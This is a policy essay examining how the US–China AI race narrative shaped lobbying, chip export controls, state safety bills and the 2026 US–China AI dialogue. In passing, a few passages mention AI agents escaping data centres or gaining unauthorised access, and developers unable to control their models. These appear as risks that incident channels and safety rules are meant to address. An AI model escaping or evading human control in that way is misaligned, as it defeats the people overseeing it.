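*When the chips are down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors dated April 2026, studies how the technology industry uses the race narrative. Much of Transformer's article on how Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race is based on the paper. One of the paper's authors wrote the article and another, Shakeel Hashim, edits Transformer, so the paper and the article are not independent sources. The article follows the narrative through adverts, lobbying documents and testimony to Congress, and examines what its promoters stood to gain.

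In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. He warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

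In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The bill, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. The website urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran adverts about protecting America's competitive edge against China.

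When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Competition may well be relevant to how fast data centres should be built. But a careful analysis of the rivalry would probably find that some of a company's requests matter a great deal to the outcome and others hardly at all. Since OpenAI made the same argument for every proposal, it probably didn't use that argument to choose them.

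The campaigns have since moved into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has launched two super PACs of its own.

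Transformer accepts that some people who tell this story sincerely believe it. Few of these cases look like goal replacement, because Meta and Andreessen Horowitz never set out to prevent extinction. OpenAI is a better candidate because it promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and by 2025 it was asking for help to win. But Altman had used the China argument a year before the charter, so OpenAI may have had both aims from the start.

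### Whether safety laws would have passed anyway

These cases show that companies used the China argument, but not that it worked. The website asked voters to contact their legislators, but California's legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed a weaker law on catastrophic risk a year later, even though fear of China had become much more intense after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. This suggests that the burden a law places on companies matters more than how worried people are about China.

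Senators, too, can want to beat China and still leave the states free to regulate AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Less than two months later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, which Cruz had championed.

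The goal of winning the race has also supported opposite policies on chip exports. Officials under President Biden restricted chip sales partly because they feared that whoever built AGI first would dominate. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If the goal of beating China can justify either policy, something else decided between them, perhaps officials' beliefs about AGI or their ties to particular companies.

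Even without talk of a race, companies would have had other arguments against regulation. The AI Now Institute has described how they use the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules, which the technology industry was fighting long before anyone in Washington worried about Chinese AI. The head of the American Edge Project mentions China and complains about a "patchwork" of state laws in the same sentence. Without the rivalry, the super PACs would still have had their money and could have spent it on adverts about jobs or innovation.

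But the argument may still change some votes, because it gives politicians a respectable reason to reject a rule their voters like. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that treating AI as an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. A survey experiment could test the argument's effect by describing the same safety bill to two groups of legislators' staff and mentioning China to only one. A study of voting records could check whether members who often talk about China oppose safety bills more than members of the same party with similar donors.

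Talk of a race with China probably matters more for treaties than for domestic laws, because anyone proposing a treaty with China has to bring the country up, while a supporter of testing rules can ignore it. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

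### Existential-risk funders and the chip controls

People who worried about extinction helped to shape the restrictions on chip sales to China. Transformer, citing a WIRED investigation, attributes the main work on the October 2022 controls to several people whose careers overlapped at Georgetown's research centre CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

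Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, two think tanks that seem to have influenced the Biden administration. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. After ChatGPT appeared, officials increasingly adopted ideas familiar from writing on existential risk: that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country to have it.

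Transformer discloses that the same funder is now its main source of money and also funds the centre where the article's author works. These ties gave Transformer a reason to play down the funder's role, which makes its account of that role more credible.

The history is also awkward for Karnofsky, because the organisation he had helped to found was funding research on competition with China while he was warning that people would overrate that competition. This was consistent with giving weight to both frames, but it shows how hard it is to support work on competition and also control how people use that work.

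It is less clear that anyone's aims changed. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials privately described every move on AI as meant to keep China from winning. But that describes a whole administration, most of which had never worked on existential risk, so it doesn't show that people concerned about existential risk had changed their goals. The same administration also issued an executive order that required developers to share safety-test results. Existential-risk researchers were not the only people who wanted export controls, either. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and both parties were already hostile to China.

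Caution is also a good argument for the controls, because they slow one competitor without speeding up the other. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. That is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of one advanced Nvidia chip, against 6.89 million for the United States. He adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to chips is their main constraint.

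Critics reply that scarcity has made Chinese developers more inventive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and uncertainty in China, but describes how developers adapted with software improvements and models that need less computing power. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

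Scott Alexander rejects this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025). He says researchers in both countries were already trying as hard as they could to use chips efficiently, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. He also says that people who think scarcity helps China usually stop believing it helps anyone when he asks whether the United States should therefore burden its own developers with extremely strict safety rules.

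The cautious defence of the chip controls still depends on someone using the time they provide. Opponents of regulation could also use the talk of a race with China that helped to justify the controls. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said the model proved Trump right to revoke the order, which had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Existential-risk strategists may have won chip controls partly with an argument that later helped to defend the loss of a safety rule. The damage is probably limited, because companies had been using the argument themselves since at least 2017.

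### What safety rules would cost

Alexander's essay mainly addresses the claim that safety rules would make America lose. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks how far the rules would set America back.

He estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks is worth one to two years of progress. The main American bills on AI safety require large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He estimates that the tests would cost about $25 million, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He allows another 1% for outside audits and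 devices that report where chips are, which he expects to be demanded next. Together, these requirements would reduce a 10-to-1 advantage to about 9.8 to 1.

If we use his own conversion between computing power and time, and assume steady growth, a 2% increase in cost would set American developers back three to six days. Even if he were wrong by a factor of five, the delay would be less than a month.

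Alexander's figure for computing power seems about right. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. But if Chinese models are now only a few months behind, as recent comparisons suggest, the extra computing power gives the US a smaller lead than Alexander thought.

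On these figures, chip sales matter much more to the race than safety rules do. Alexander cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing sales of advanced chips could reduce this to about twice as much. He points out that Sacks cited the race in opposing safety rules while trying to loosen export controls. If someone worries about a 2% cost but not about losing most of the computing advantage, fear of China probably isn't his main reason for opposing the rules. The US government has since allowed some of the sales that Alexander warned against.

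Alexander makes an exception for laws about present harms. A Colorado law requires organisations that use AI for important decisions to check it every year for discrimination. The burden falls on schools, hospitals and small businesses, and Alexander thinks everyday use of AI is where China has the best chance of winning. If he is right, existential-risk campaigners who join a coalition against biased AI could end up defending rules that do help China gain some ground on the US. He doesn't estimate how much, so this is only a reason to check a coalition's demands one by one.

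The best objection to Alexander's argument is that he counts the expense of running a test but not the delay if a model fails it. Suppose the United States is four months ahead, and a law makes a developer hold back its best model until it can fix a dangerous flaw. If the repair takes six months, the lead is gone, even if the test was cheap. The rules that do the most to prevent extinction have to be able to stop a developer, so the delay they cause is the hardest to limit in advance.

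This answer works as an objection to a strict law, but hardly to the bills Alexander discusses, which mostly require developers to write things down and report them. It also assumes that a model with a dangerous flaw would have helped the United States win. If the flaw is that its developer can't control it, releasing it sooner might make the United States lose. People who disagree about holding such a model back therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous it is, and only partly about China.

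Alexander says that most people who want to stop AI development altogether want both countries to stop. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, also objects to that, arguing that the United States would obey an agreement because its courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its members didn't. It compares this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's violations of nuclear arms control agreements. The risk of cheating is a good reason to refuse any agreement that depends on trust, but a much weaker reason to refuse one with inspections, and it has no bearing on a domestic law that requires nothing of China.

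Alexander thinks safety rules might even help the United States in the race. Security that stops an AI system from escaping a data centre also makes it harder for spies to get in, and devices that report chips' locations would make the chips harder to smuggle. A small rule now might also prevent a disaster that would lead to much harsher rules later. These benefits are plausible, but he has put numbers only on the costs.

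### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI safety with each other in 2026, which suggests that talk of a race has not simply displaced it. After Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one purpose was to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers could exploit it.

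US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to the United States, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Washington calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing uses the term "artificial intelligence" but says it respects the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The American name does not show that both governments are discussing the same danger.

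On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump said afterwards they both wanted reasonable AI rules for safety, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Minval Politika reported that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed AI must not carry out major military operations by itself. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons.

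Bessent's positions show how rivalry and safety can go together. In the spring he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. By the autumn he was planning to compare testing methods with China. His views may not have changed, since someone who wants to beat a rival can still want to know when one of the rival's AI agents has escaped.

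But dangerous new models and a truce in the trade war both gave the governments a reason to meet, so rivalry may not have started the talks. Competition seems mainly to have limited what they could agree on. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the results of that month's summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

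Rivals can cooperate most easily where an exchange helps each side control its own AI without making the other's AI more powerful. The last column of the next table is a rough judgment.

| Subject | What the two sides would exchange | Would it help the rival's AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Warnings that an AI agent has escaped or done damage | Hardly |
| Weapons | Promises that people will make certain decisions | No, but promises are hard to check |
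| Testing | Methods for finding dangerous abilities | Somewhat, because a test of hacking skill can also serve as training |
| Protection from criminals | Ways to keep models from being stolen | Hardly, though each side's own spies would find theft harder |
| Chips | Records of where chips are and what they are doing | A little, because they reveal each side's strength |

Incident warnings are probably the best place to start, but even they depend on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental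 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. So an American politician who blocks a reporting law in order to beat China also makes it harder to learn about incidents involving Chinese AI.

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opened with the claim that the United States was racing for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests how a false belief that China is racing could become true. Alexander predicts that American safety rules would have the opposite effect, strengthening the position of people in China who want similar rules.

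Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP before the dialogue began that the two countries could share experience of AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment. He also thought discussing chip exports at separate meetings would improve the atmosphere. That may be good advice for a first conversation, but it would be harder to follow in negotiations on a slowdown, because China would be asked to limit its AI while the United States restricted its access to chips.

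### Studying competition without adopting its aim

Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but thinks that moving as fast as possible at home while denying China as much technology as possible could have far worse results than the threat it responds to. By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Because the purpose of such a programme is to race, evidence that China isn't racing, or that nobody can control the resulting AGI, would count against having the programme at all, not only against its methods.

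Feith's recommendation is a harder case. He argues that computing power is China's main weakness in the AI race and that the American advantage will last only if the United States and its allies adopt policies to preserve it. Someone who wants time for safety work and someone who wants to win could both agree. They would disagree if circumstances changed:

| What happens | Someone who wants time for safety | Someone who wants to win |
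|---|---|---|
| China offers to accept inspections if the United States loosens the controls | Considers the trade, since an agreement might buy more time than the lead does | Refuses, unless the inspections would slow only China |
| An American developer finds that it can't control its next model | Uses part of the lead to pause | Looks for a repair that costs no ground |
| American developers use the whole lead to go faster | Sees much less reason for the controls | Thinks the controls are working |

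An existential-risk strategist can therefore support Feith's recommendation, but should ask for more than he needs to. She would want the government to commit in advance to slowing down and to say which controls it would give up in return for inspections. She would also want it to enforce its existing controls. Alexander reports that the agency responsible for stopping smuggling has only about $50 million a year for its work on chips. If she can't think of anything China could offer that would be worth giving up part of the lead, she has probably started to treat the lead as the goal.
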